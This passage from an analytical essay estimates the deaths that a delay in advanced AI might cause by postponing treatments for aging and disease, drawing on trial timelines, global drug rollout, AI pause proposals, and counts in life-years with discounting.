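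Loyal is running a trial with 1,300 dogs at 70 veterinary clinics to test whether the pill lengthens life. The first dog received it in December 2023, recruitment took until July 2025, and the study should last about four years. Loyal's *The first longevity drugs for your dog* explains that including younger dogs would have made the trial longer.

So far, the shortcut has saved less time than Loyal hoped. In February 2025, Loyal expected to finish the safety and manufacturing sections by the end of that year (Loyal, 2025). If conditional approval comes in 2027, the drug will go on sale at most about a year before the trial is due to end. Loyal also expected to sell two drugs for large dogs in 2027, but a November announcement still places one of them in early development (Argenta and Loyal, *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt*, 2026).

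Early sale would be riskier for people. Once patients can buy a drug, few will accept an even chance of getting a placebo, so researchers may never complete the trial needed to show whether the drug works. This matters little if a treatment halves the death rate, because even a short trial would show the benefit. But if the effect is small, doctors might prescribe the treatment for decades without knowing whether it helps.

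### What emergency rules could shorten

The Covid vaccines are the best precedent for fast testing. The first volunteers received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in spring 2020, and regulators authorized it that December. More than 40,000 people joined its main trial within about four months. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. BIO cautioned that this speed was not the norm.

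The rapid spread of the virus and the strength of the vaccine also helped the companies. By mid-November, 170 participants had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. With an effect that large, a few dozen cases would have been enough to show that the vaccine worked. But the trial was too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, that doctors linked to the vaccine only in 2021, after millions of people had received it.

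Governments have since made smaller changes. In the US, a voucher program aims to cut the FDA's final review from about 10–12 months to one or two. Fidler (2026) reports in *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill* that the program, which he calls controversial, led to the fast approval of a new Merck drug in July 2026. In September 2025, China's regulator introduced a 30-working-day review for trials of some innovative drugs, half the usual limit. Britain's new trial regulations, in force since April 2026, combine the medicines regulator's review and the ethics review in one application.

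Teslo recommends that the US copy an older Australian system. There, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and researchers only have to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones, though this is a rough estimate.

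All these measures shorten the wait for permission, which takes months. Recruitment and idle time take years, so an emergency program would have to reduce them too. The table shows how it might do this for a treatment that halves the death rate. The lengths of the early trials, the gaps and all the emergency steps are assumptions.

| Step | Ordinary rules | Emergency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 4 years | 1 year |
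| Gaps between trials | 1 year | none |
| Recruiting 3,000 people | 1.4 years | 0.3 years |
| Waiting for 66 deaths | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Final review | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| **Total** | **8.9 years** | **3.0 years** |

If the pass-through were 1, saving those six years would bring the treatment forward by as much as getting advanced AI six years sooner. Governments could change these rules whether or not they also slowed AI.

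For a drug that lowered death rates by 20%, waiting for enough deaths to measure the effect would take 13 years instead of 1.5. Emergency rules would then reduce the total time from about 20 years to about 14. If the drug took effect quickly, a government could shorten the wait to a year by enrolling 35,000 people, fewer than joined the main Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial. Enrolling more people would not shorten the wait this much for a drug that gradually slowed aging, or for side effects that take a decade to appear.

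Regulators could limit the danger from late side effects by admitting the oldest patients first. Most 90-year-olds would die within a decade without treatment, so they might reasonably accept a therapy that could cause cancer ten years later. A healthy 40-year-old has much more to lose and could wait to see how the first patients fared.

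## How long treatments take to reach patients worldwide

The estimate of 54 million avertable deaths a year assumes that everyone in the world gets the treatments. New medicines have often taken longer to spread worldwide than to pass their trials, and many have never reached a large share of the people who needed them.

From 1996, doctors in rich countries could control HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying. AIDS deaths in the United States fell sharply within two years. Worldwide, AIDS deaths did not peak until 2004, when 2.1 million people died. WHO's *Progress on Global Access to HIV Antiretroviral Therapy* (2006) estimates that at the end of 2003, only 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking the drugs, or 7% of those who needed them. WHO and UNAIDS, the United Nations program on AIDS, set a target of treating 3 million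 people by the end of 2005. By then, these countries had 1.3 million people on treatment, or 20% of those in need, and they had nearly 3 million two years later.

Those early percentages include only people who were ill enough to need the drugs by the standards of the time. Doctors now recommend treatment for everyone with HIV, so the table uses that larger group. The table draws on UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026), WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2026* (2026) and WHO's *Immunization coverage*.

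| Treatment | Available from | Share of people reached worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | 23% after 14 years, 47% after 19, 68% after 24, 78% after 29 |
| Hepatitis C pills | 2013 | 20% after 11 years |
| HPV vaccine | 2006 | 17% of girls after 13 years, 33% after 19 |

A 12-week course of hepatitis C pills cures more than 95% of patients. Yet of the 68 million people who had the virus at some time between 2015 and 2024, only 13 million received treatment. The number treated each year peaked in 2018 and 2019, when Egypt set out to test its whole population and treat everyone infected. Coverage of the HPV vaccine, which protects against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, is still far below WHO's target of 90% of girls by 2030.

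Coverage can also stop rising. The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis is cheap and decades old, but its coverage has stayed within the same narrow range since 2009 (UNICEF, 2026). In 2025, 85% of the world's infants received all three doses. HIV treatment may be approaching a similar plateau. In 2025, the number of people taking the drugs grew by about a million, compared with an average of about 1.6 million a year from 2015 to 2024, and international funding fell by 18%. In July 2026, UNAIDS (2026) called the response to HIV "extremely fragile".

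### What sets the pace

Supply and price currently limit access to GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. The drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. Even if production expands rapidly, they will reach fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit by 2030, according to PAHO's *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*. Scientific American reports that WHO's best case is about 100 million people reached in the next few years.

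Price is also a barrier. *The GLP‐1–Mitochondria Axis in Metabolic Aging* cites research suggesting that companies could make semaglutide for a fraction of its market price. *Incretin analogues as cardiovascular agents* reports that a pen of the diabetes version cost about $150–350 in many low- and middle-income countries in early 2026. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *GLP-1 innovation is accelerating* examined 19 diabetes projects in late development and found access plans for only ten. Only two of those plans included measures to make prices fair.

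Patents keep prices high by preventing other companies from selling copies. India's patent on semaglutide expired on March 20, 2026, and generic versions soon cost as little as $14 a month. Monthly sales rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, according to Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). Most of that growth came by the end of April, and the research firm that collected the figures describes the market as "plateauing". Even if each unit treats one person for a month, only about one in 3,000 Indians is taking the drug.

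Some people who could afford semaglutide don't want it, or can't decide for themselves. *印度糖尿病全球第二多，月费降至14美元，GLP-1减肥药为何仍卖不动？* (杨, 2026) describes patients who hide their injections because others see the drug as a shortcut, and women who need their husbands or in-laws to agree to the expense. By July, Indian sales had reached only about a fifth of what the bank Nomura had forecast for the whole year. This comparison understates demand, because generics had been on sale for only four months and falling prices reduce revenue even when more people buy.

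For hepatitis C, the largest obstacle is diagnosis. People can carry the virus for decades without symptoms, and doctors had diagnosed only 36% of those who had it. About 54% of those diagnosed received treatment. Treating everyone already diagnosed would raise the share of infected people treated from 20% to 36%, while diagnosing everyone would raise it to 54% at the same treatment rate. A treatment for aging would largely avoid this problem, because everyone above a certain age would be a candidate.

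A treatment also needs health workers to give it and follow up with patients. WHO's 2006 review of the HIV campaign concluded that drug supply, funding, testing and trained staff had limited its pace more than demand had. Between June 2004 and the end of 2005, the number of sites offering the drugs in poorer countries grew from about 500 to more than 5,100, partly because governments let a wider range of health workers provide them.

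More recently, Togo made a similar change to prevent mothers from passing hepatitis B to their babies, using a drug that was already widely available. It had relied on specialists to treat pregnant women with the virus and had set aside no money for the drug. After officials visited Burkina Faso, where nurses and midwives share this work, Togo simplified its program. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of pregnant women tested rose from 45% to 90%, and the share of women with the virus who received the drug rose from almost none to 58%.

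### A cheap pill and a therapy made for one patient

A low price does not guarantee wide use. A daily pill that can control hepatitis B costs less than $10 a month in many countries. About 240 million people have a chronic infection, and around half of them are eligible for treatment, according to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026). Only 10 million were receiving treatment in 2024, about 8% of those eligible. Hepatitis B killed 1.1 million people that year, 17% more than in 2015.

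Some therapies are much harder to supply. The first approved CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, uses each patient's own cells. Doctors collect blood stem cells and send them to a specialized facility, where technicians edit, test and freeze them. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow before doctors return the edited cells. The process takes months and requires a well-equipped hospital. Many frail 90-year-olds would not survive the chemotherapy. The treatment's US list price at launch was $2.2 million.

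Treating a billion people with pills at $10 a month would cost $120 billion a year, around 1% of world health spending. Treating them with the cell therapy at $2.2 million each would cost $2,200 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in 20 years. A single treatment may last a lifetime, but 20 years of pills would still cost about a thousandth as much. The price of the cell therapy would fall as manufacturers gained experience, but they would still have to make a separate batch of cells for each patient, while a factory can make millions of pills in one batch.

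Antibody drugs fall between these extremes. Manufacturers grow them in living cells, but every patient gets the same product. *Global health and economic impact of expanding the WHO essential medicines list* estimates that 25% of people with psoriasis, a skin disease, have access to such drugs in high-income countries, 10% in upper-middle-income countries, 1% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries. The researchers chose these round figures based on patchy national data, but the steep decline with income is plausible.

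The partial reprogramming therapy now in its first human trial is also the same for every patient, so factories could make it in batches. A version for the whole body would need far more material per person than the trial's injection into the eye, and nobody yet knows what that would cost. If advanced AI finds several ways to treat aging, a pill that makes many people biologically five years younger could postpone more deaths than a cell therapy that makes a few people 30 years younger.

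### Whether advanced AI would shorten the rollout

Past rollouts were slow partly because factories, money and trained staff were scarce, and advanced AI could make all three more plentiful. AI systems could design drugs that are easier to manufacture, and robots could help build and run the factories. Phone software could do some of the diagnosis and follow-up that poor countries don't have enough doctors to do. Economic growth would help too. In his 2024 essay, Amodei described growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a dream scenario, which would make their economies about six times as large in ten years. He was less confident about this than about AI's ability to invent new technology, because human obstacles matter more in economic development.

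Politics and poverty already keep people from cheap treatments that work. Tuberculosis is curable and hepatitis B is treatable, yet each still kills roughly a million people a year. Winnie Byanyima, the head of UNAIDS, said in June 2026, "We know how to end AIDS," as allAfrica reports. "The question now is political: will we invest or will we retreat?" The newest HIV drug, lenacapavir, is an injection that prevents infection for six months. By March 2026, nine months after its first approval for prevention, it had reached just over 6,000 people in five African countries. UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive drugs, according to Positively Positive (2026), a Canadian HIV website.

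Childhood vaccination suggests that economic growth alone may not be enough to get treatments to everyone. The world economy has grown by more than half since 2009, but the share of infants who complete the basic course of vaccines has hardly changed. About half of the children who miss some or all of their doses live in just ten countries, including Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Yemen. Making more vaccines would do little for families who cannot safely travel to a clinic.

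But poverty does not always prevent high coverage. In eastern and southern Africa, 85% of people with HIV receive treatment, compared with 80% in western and central Europe and North America. The number of people on treatment in sub-Saharan Africa grew eightfold in the two years to the end of 2005, once governments and foreign donors made it a priority. Egypt's campaign against hepatitis C was also a political choice. A treatment for aging might attract more support than treatments for these diseases because every voter and head of government would eventually need it, whereas hepatitis B is easier to neglect because most people who have it don't know they do.

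The case that AI would speed up rollout is therefore strongest for the years when factories can't meet demand. AI could plausibly shorten that period a great deal, especially for a pill. It seems much less likely to help treatments reach the last 15–20% of patients quickly, because many of them live where the state is weak or at war, or have reasons to refuse treatment.

### Missing and late patients in the estimate

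If a treatment never reaches some of the people who need it, their deaths are not avertable and don't belong in the estimate:

avertable deaths = deaths postponed at full coverage × share of those deaths among people the treatment reaches.

Suppose treatments could postpone 54 million deaths a year from 2041, but never reach 30% of the people who need them. They would then postpone only 37.8 million deaths a year, so a one-year delay in AI with a pass-through of 1 would cause 37.8 million extra deaths rather than 54 million. The other 16.2 million people would die each year whether or not AI was delayed.

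If the treatments instead reach that 30% in 2051, ten years after everyone else, a one-year delay postpones their treatment too, to 2052. The total returns to 54 million extra deaths, as it does for any slow rollout if the delay shifts all of it, but 16.2 million of those deaths happen ten years later than the rest.

This assumes that when the later group gets treated depends on when AI arrives. If patients are waiting for a patent to expire, it does, because a drug invented a year later will usually become cheap a year later. But if they are waiting for clinics that their government will finish in 2051 regardless, a drug that arrives in 2042 instead of 2041 reaches them no later, so the pass-through for that group is zero.

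| Coverage without the delay | Extra deaths from a one-year delay | When they happen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 2041 | 54 million | 2041 |
| 70% in 2041, the rest never | 37.8 million | 2041 |
| 70% in 2041, the rest in 2051 | 54 million | 37.8 million in 2041, 16.2 million in 2051 |
| 70% in 2041, the rest when clinics open in 2051 | 37.8 million | 2041 |

The share in the formula is a share of deaths, not of people. Low-income countries have young populations, so a treatment for aging that failed to reach 30% of the world's people could miss a smaller share of the deaths it might have postponed. An estimate can account for this by calculating results separately for groups of countries. *Impacts of medications for obesity on global health and the environment* does this for GLP-1 drugs, using three scenarios: access only in high-income countries, access in upper-middle-income countries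 as well, and access for everyone.

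## Estimating the extra deaths from a one-year delay

In the formula for extra deaths, pass-through is the hardest input to guess directly, because it depends on everything else a treatment has to wait for. Listing the steps in order and asking which will finish last makes pass-through easier to estimate.

### The critical path

Some steps in developing a treatment must follow one another, while others can run side by side. The longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path, sets the finishing date. If a step on this path runs late, so does the whole project. Other steps have slack, meaning they can run late for a while without affecting the finishing date.

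Suppose advanced AI will be ready in year 5 and will then take two years to find a candidate drug for aging, so the drug is ready in year 7. The trial can't start until year 9, when researchers will finish collecting data from a large group of volunteers to show that an aging clock can be measured in place of deaths. If AI comes a year late, the drug is ready in year 8 and the trial still starts in year 9. If AI comes three years late, the drug is ready in year 10 and the trial starts one year late.

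| Delay in AI | Trial starts in | Delay in treatment | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | year 9 | none | 0 |
| 2 years | year 9 | none | 0 |
| 3 years | year 10 | 1 year | 0.33 |
| 5 years | year 12 | 3 years | 0.6 |
| 10 years | year 17 | 8 years | 0.8 |

The pass-through rises with the length of the delay, so one can't estimate the toll of a ten-year delay by multiplying a one-year figure by ten. Nobody knows the slack in advance, but for a short delay, the average pass-through is roughly the chance that AI will be the last thing needed for the treatment. If that chance is 60%, the average pass-through is about 0.6, although for any single treatment it will probably be 0 or 1.

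The example assumes that AI can't help to collect the data. If it can, even a step that continues during the delay will finish later. Suppose researchers working without AI would complete the data in year 13, and AI doubles their pace from year 5. Eight years of work remain at that point and take four, so the data are again complete in year 9. If AI arrives in year 6, seven years of work remain and take three and a half, and the data are complete halfway through year 9 instead of at its start. The one-year delay in AI costs half a year. In general, if AI would make a step *k* times as fast, and people carry on at the ordinary speed until it arrives,

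pass-through = 1 − 1/*k*.

A step that AI can't speed up has a pass-through of 0, and a step that AI makes ten times as fast has a pass-through of 0.9.

The same rule applies to drug projects that are already under way when AI arrives. In the earlier table, AI made a 15-year project 1.6, 2.7 or 6 times as fast, depending on how much shorter human testing became. For projects spread evenly over those 15 years, the average pass-through would be 0.37, 0.63 or 0.83. Nobody makes progress during the delay on a therapy that only advanced AI could design, so its pass-through is 1 unless it also has to wait for something else.

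### What the policy forbids

A ban on all large models would probably delay medicine the most, because it would stop both general AI scientists and large models of cells or proteins.

The main pause proposals are more limited. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 model, until developers can guarantee their safety. Its proposal does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

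*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for safe AI built for particular applications.

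In a similar draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Article IV* allows exceptions for medical technology if two-thirds of the treaty's executive council agree, even for training runs above the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also mentions specialized training for medical purposes. Using these exceptions could still be slow. Under *Article IV*, a developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it first. The treaty's agency then has 30 days to respond, but can extend that period without limit.

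A commenter on *The costs of caution* thinks such exceptions could save nearly all the benefits, because the dangerous systems look like large language models and the medical ones mostly do not. Barnett, by contrast, thinks medicine needs general AI. Researchers have used both kinds so far. AlphaFold and the software behind rentosertib are specialized, but GPT-5, a general model, planned the experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The exceptions would most protect the design of molecules, where AI already helps a great deal. They would do less for choosing drug targets and planning research, and they would not cover the AI that Amodei expects to do nearly everything a biologist does.

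Other proposals would allow advanced AI and restrict only what comes after it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence can get, with the limit rising as safety measures and human abilities improve. An AI that matched the best human scientists would presumably be allowed. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario describing what its writers think should happen, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox point out that economic growth would still roughly double every year during this slowdown. It makes little sense to put the deaths from such a delay at 540 million (ten years at 54 million a year), because very capable AI would already be at work during that decade.

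Bostrom prefers a still later delay. He would move quickly until AGI exists, then pause briefly before deploying it widely, often for some months or a few years in his models. If the developer locked the system away during the pause, treatments held up only by the lack of AI would be delayed by the full length of the pause. But Bostrom also mentions specialized uses of AGI that don't require full deployment. If the developer let medical researchers use the system under supervision, a one-year pause might hardly delay treatments at all. The pass-through could be close to 1 or close to 0 for pauses of the same length, depending on who has access.

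The mildest proposals slow only the development of better AI and don't restrict medical use. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI, partly because of its benefits, but he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Biologists could use the new model during that wait.

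Lifland estimated how much such rules would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to advanced AI as defined here. If companies applied the 60–90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the delay would be about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a delay of about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, presumably because the waits add up from one model to the next. Anthropic is also postponing one large training run by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The resulting delay can therefore be longer or shorter than the wait a policy imposes.

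### Catching up, or never restarting

AI developers could make up some of the lost time after a pause. Bostrom notes that if work on chips and algorithms continued during the pause, companies would have much more to build with when it ended, and progress could then be explosive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a one-year ban that covered only large training runs, a company could train the system it had planned with a third of the computing. Their treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, but this would also lengthen the delay in medicine. A known end date would also help companies catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expected a limit to expire could use the time to prepare.

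If AI development makes up some of the lost time after a pause, AI is delayed by less than the length of the pause. Less of that delay passes through to medicine if medicine catches up after AI arrives. An estimate can include both effects, but it should not count the same saved months twice.

The opposite danger is that a short pause never ends. Suppose ordinary research would produce the treatments 40 years after AI would have, and a planned one-year pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If the pass-through is otherwise 1, the expected delay in treatments is

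0.95 × 1 year + 0.05 × 40 years ≈ 3 years.

Measured against the planned year, the pass-through is about 3. Even a 1% chance of permanence would raise it to 1.4.

People disagree about how likely this is. wolajacy expects a pause to bring on an AI winter and argues that only the slow improvement of computer chips would then drive progress. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, and compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but less reliably if one international body controls the timing.

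The risk therefore seems much greater for a global treaty than for a single company, whose pause serves no purpose once a rival catches up. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed initial period for an AI agreement, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming development. Some proposals deliberately allow a long pause. Scher and colleagues expect that theirs could last for decades, and PauseAI's would never allow training to resume if nobody could solve the safety problem. An estimate for a one-year delay does not apply to either proposal.

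### Three illustrative cases

The three cases below illustrate the full formula for a one-year delay in advanced AI and are not forecasts. They use the number of deaths in 2023 and leave out the risk of a permanent pause.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability that AI brings the treatments first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Avertable deaths a year | 54 million | 30 million | 10 million |
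| **Extra deaths from a one-year delay** | **54 million** | **9 million** | **0.4 million** |
| **Extra deaths per day of delay** | **148,000** | **25,000** | **1,100** |

The high case takes the slogan literally. It assumes that everyone in the world gets treatments that lower their risk of death to that of a healthy young adult, that AI is certain to provide them, and that the wait for AI is the only thing delaying them. *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closest to supporting this case, although Amodei expects trials and biology to limit the pace. The evidence is much weaker than the inputs suggest. Nobody has rejuvenated a person, and after 29 years HIV drugs had reached only 78% of the people who needed them. If the treatments did all this, the total could still be higher than 54 million, because the number of deaths is rising and about 70 million a year could be avertable by 2041.

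The middle case uses 30 million avertable deaths, slightly more than would be postponed in the first year if everyone became biologically eight years younger. A therapy that reversed aging would postpone about the same number if it reached people who account for roughly two-thirds of the deaths it could postpone. The pass-through of 0.6 is close to the 0.63 for ordinary drug projects when AI also halves the time spent on human testing.

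The probability of 0.5 is the least certain of these inputs. AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics and clearly helps to design molecules, while ordinary research has not yet produced a proven treatment for human aging, so AI has a good chance of producing one first. But AI-discovered drugs have shown only a small advantage in phase 2, and treatments for aging may never work. The figure of 0.5 is a judgment because no data set provides this probability, and 0.3 or 0.7 would also be reasonable.

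The middle case's 9 million extra deaths is again an average. If the pass-through represents a 60% chance that AI is the last step, and that chance is independent of the other probability, a one-year delay has a 30% chance of causing 30 million extra deaths and a 70% chance of causing none.

In the low case, AI helps to cure cancer and halve deaths from heart disease and stroke. This would postpone 20 million deaths a year if the treatments reached every patient, but they reach only half. HIV drugs took 19 years to reach that share. Thousands of researchers already work on these diseases, and the exceptions in pause proposals would let narrow AI continue to help them, so advanced AI has only a 20% chance of producing the treatments first. The pass-through is 0.2 because the arrival of treatments depends mostly on trials, human data and clinics. The true toll could be even lower, as in the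 critical-path example, where a one-year delay caused no extra deaths.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.2 to 1 | 3 to 15 million |
| Probability | 0.2 to 1 | 3.6 to 18 million |
| Avertable deaths | 10 to 54 million a year | 3 to 16.2 million |

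The probability affects the estimate slightly more than the other two inputs do. Better knowledge of any of the three would help about equally, and no single input explains why the high case is 135 times the low one. If a pause could become permanent, however, pass-through matters most. In the example with a 5% chance of permanence, pass-through is 3 and the middle case rises to 45 million deaths, more than any change in the table produces.

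The three inputs also tend to be correlated, because they all depend on how capable AI is at biology. An AI that made research ten times as fast would be more likely to find a treatment before ordinary research did. It would probably find stronger treatments, and it would speed up data collection, which raises the pass-through. The correlation is not perfect, because a war or a shortage of clinics could limit access even to an excellent therapy.

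Ignoring the correlation can badly distort the average. Suppose someone gives the high case a 10% chance, the middle case 50% and the low case 40%. The mean number of extra deaths is

0.1 × 54 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 10 million.

If the same person averaged each input separately and then multiplied the averages, the result would be 0.48 × 0.43 × 24.4 million, or about 5 million deaths. That is half as many, because multiplying the averages ignores the tendency for high values of one input to go with high values of the others.

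Anyone weighing a delay against its safety benefits needs the mean, because it includes the small chance of a very large toll. But the high case accounts for more than half of the mean in this example, though it has only a 10% chance. Raising that chance to 20%, and lowering the middle case's by the same amount, would increase the mean from 10 million to nearly 15 million. Readers can see how much the mean depends on the high case only if the estimate also gives the weights and the range, for example "about 10 million, with cases from 0.4 million to 54 million".

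### A checklist of common errors

- Using the length of the policy instead of the delay in AI. At 150,000 deaths a day, a six-week postponement of one training run would cost 6.3 million lives. With Lifland's two or three days and the middle case, the figure is 50,000 to 75,000.
- Counting everyone who dies during a pause as a victim of it, when the extra deaths mostly come years later.
- Using all deaths in the world, including those that the treatments could not postpone or would not reach.
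- Adding up the deaths from separate diseases as if people cured of one would not die of another.
- Lowering the estimate because trials are slow. Slow trials reduce the toll only if AI would have had to wait for them anyway.
- Multiplying a one-year result by ten or thirty without checking the slack and when ordinary research would catch up.
- Counting an exception for medical AI twice, once as a lower probability and again as fewer avertable deaths.
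- Giving one number without the range, or multiplying the averages of inputs that rise and fall together.

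## Counting life-years instead of deaths

The estimates so far count deaths, giving each one the same weight. A newborn's death counts as much as that of a 95-year-old woman, though at today's death rates the newborn loses most of a century of life and the woman perhaps three years. This difference matters a great deal when treatments for aging are delayed, because most of the people who die during the delay would be old.

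Demographers allow for age by calculating years of life lost (YLL). They multiply the deaths at each age by the years a person of that age would have had left under a reference life table, and add up the results:

YLL = Σ (deaths at age *x* × remaining years at age *x*).

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates that the 60.0 million deaths in 2023 led to 1.81 billion years of life lost (YLL), or 30 years per death. In 2000, YLL were 2.06 billion, or about 41 years per death. Deaths rose by 18% between those years, but YLL fell by 12%, mainly because far fewer children died.

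### An ideal life table

The mean age at death in 2023 was 63, so a loss of 30 years implies that these people would otherwise have lived to 93 on average. This is optimistic because the GBD measures lost years against a table that combines the lowest death rate in any country at each age. No country has rates this low at every age. A newborn with these death rates could expect to live about 90 years, compared with 87 for a girl and 81 for a boy born in Japan.

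The people who died would have had fewer years left than the ideal table implies, partly because most of them lived in countries with much higher death rates than the table uses. They were also sicker, on average, than other people their age, and many had a second disease that would soon have killed them.

The GBD uses the ideal table anyway because it treats people in all countries alike. If researchers used local life expectancy, a 40-year-old woman's death would count for less in Chad than in Japan because Chadians die younger.

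### How the ranking of causes changes

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | YLL | YLL per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorders of newborns | 1.6 million | 146 million | about 90 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.8 million | 41 million | 49 |
| Pneumonia and similar infections | 2.5 million | 98 million | 39 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0 million | 38 million | 37 |
| All infections, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes | 10.3 million | 553 million | 54 |
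| Non-communicable diseases and injuries | 49.7 million | 1,256 million | 25 |

Ischaemic heart disease and stroke kill the most people, but *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* ranks disorders of newborns as the leading cause of years of life lost (YLL). These disorders account for about 3% of deaths and 8% of YLL.

This ranking probably uses age-adjusted rates, because heart disease still seems to be ahead in the unadjusted total. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) estimates the burden of ischaemic heart disease at 193 million years, counting both early death and disability. Most of that must come from early death, so the years lost to early death alone would still be well above the 146 million for newborns.

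Aging accounts for a smaller share of the loss when it is counted in life-years instead of deaths. Non-communicable diseases and injuries cause 83% of deaths but 69% of years of life lost. Someone trying to save the most life-years with existing medicine would therefore put more effort into newborns, malaria and pneumonia than someone trying to prevent the most deaths.

### Years lost by missing a cure

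The reference life table reflects today's medicine. It gives the years a person loses by dying of pneumonia at 40, but not the years lost by missing a treatment for aging, because nobody in the table has had one. The loss from an extra death is how many more years the person would have lived with the treatment.

Suppose an 85-year-old man dies because a delay kept him from getting a drug that halves the speed of aging. At the death rates of Japanese men, he would have lived about seven more years with the drug, only one year more than an average man of 85 can expect without it. If the drug instead made him biologically eight years younger, he would have lived nine or ten more years.

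If a treatment could keep people's death rate at that of a healthy young adult, someone who died before receiving it would lose about 1,400 years of life on average, by Bostrom's calculation. With a constant death rate, average remaining life is the same at every age. A 95-year-old woman would therefore lose as many years as a newborn, so a simple count of deaths would be a fair measure.

The table applies these figures to the 54 million extra deaths of the high case.

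| Years lost per extra death | Assumption | Total for 54 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A man of 85, aging at half speed | 380 million |
| 30 | The GBD's average for today's deaths | 1.6 billion |
| 1,400 | A young adult's death rate for life | 76 billion |

Only the last row is consistent with the high case, which assumes that treatment reverses aging. The first row is included only to show how much the years per death matter.

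If the delay postpones slower aging, even a correct count of deaths during the delay would miss most of the loss, because everyone who survives the delay ages at full speed until it ends. By the earlier estimates, halving the speed of aging adds about 31 years to the life of someone who starts at 30 and about 9 years for someone who starts at 60. Each year of delay between those ages therefore reduces the gain by about 0.7 years per person. For every billion people in that age range, a one-year delay would mean the loss of roughly 700 million life-years, most of them decades in the future.

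The range of estimates is also much wider in life-years than in deaths. Judging by the Japanese and American life tables, the 0.4 million people who die in the low case would each have gained about 12 years from cures for cancer and heart disease, or 5 million years in all. The high case has 135 times as many deaths but about 16,000 times as many life-years.

In the middle case, which has 9 million extra deaths, the 30 million avertable deaths a year could come from a treatment that makes everyone eight years younger, or from one that reverses aging but reaches only some of the people who need it. The loss is 90 million life-years with the first treatment, at 10 years per death, and nearly 13 billion with the second, at 1,400 years per death. The number of deaths is the same either way, so reporting only deaths leaves out the most important difference between the two.

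### Discounting long lives

A total of 76 billion life-years depends on what happens over centuries, which nobody can predict well. Economists often discount benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. Bostrom considers only pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it is further off. The risk of dying before the benefit arrives is already in the death rate, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

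With a constant death rate *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, the remaining years are worth

∫₀^∞ e^(−(*m*+*ρ*)*t*) d*t* = 1/(*m* + *ρ*).

Discounted at 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 32.6 years. Living forever would be worth only slightly more, 1/0.03 or about 33.3 years, because years beyond the first century hardly count. The table compares the 1,400-year life with one whose death rate gives an average of 40 more years, Bostrom's figure for people alive today.

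| Discount rate | 40 more years | 1,400 more years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 1.8 |

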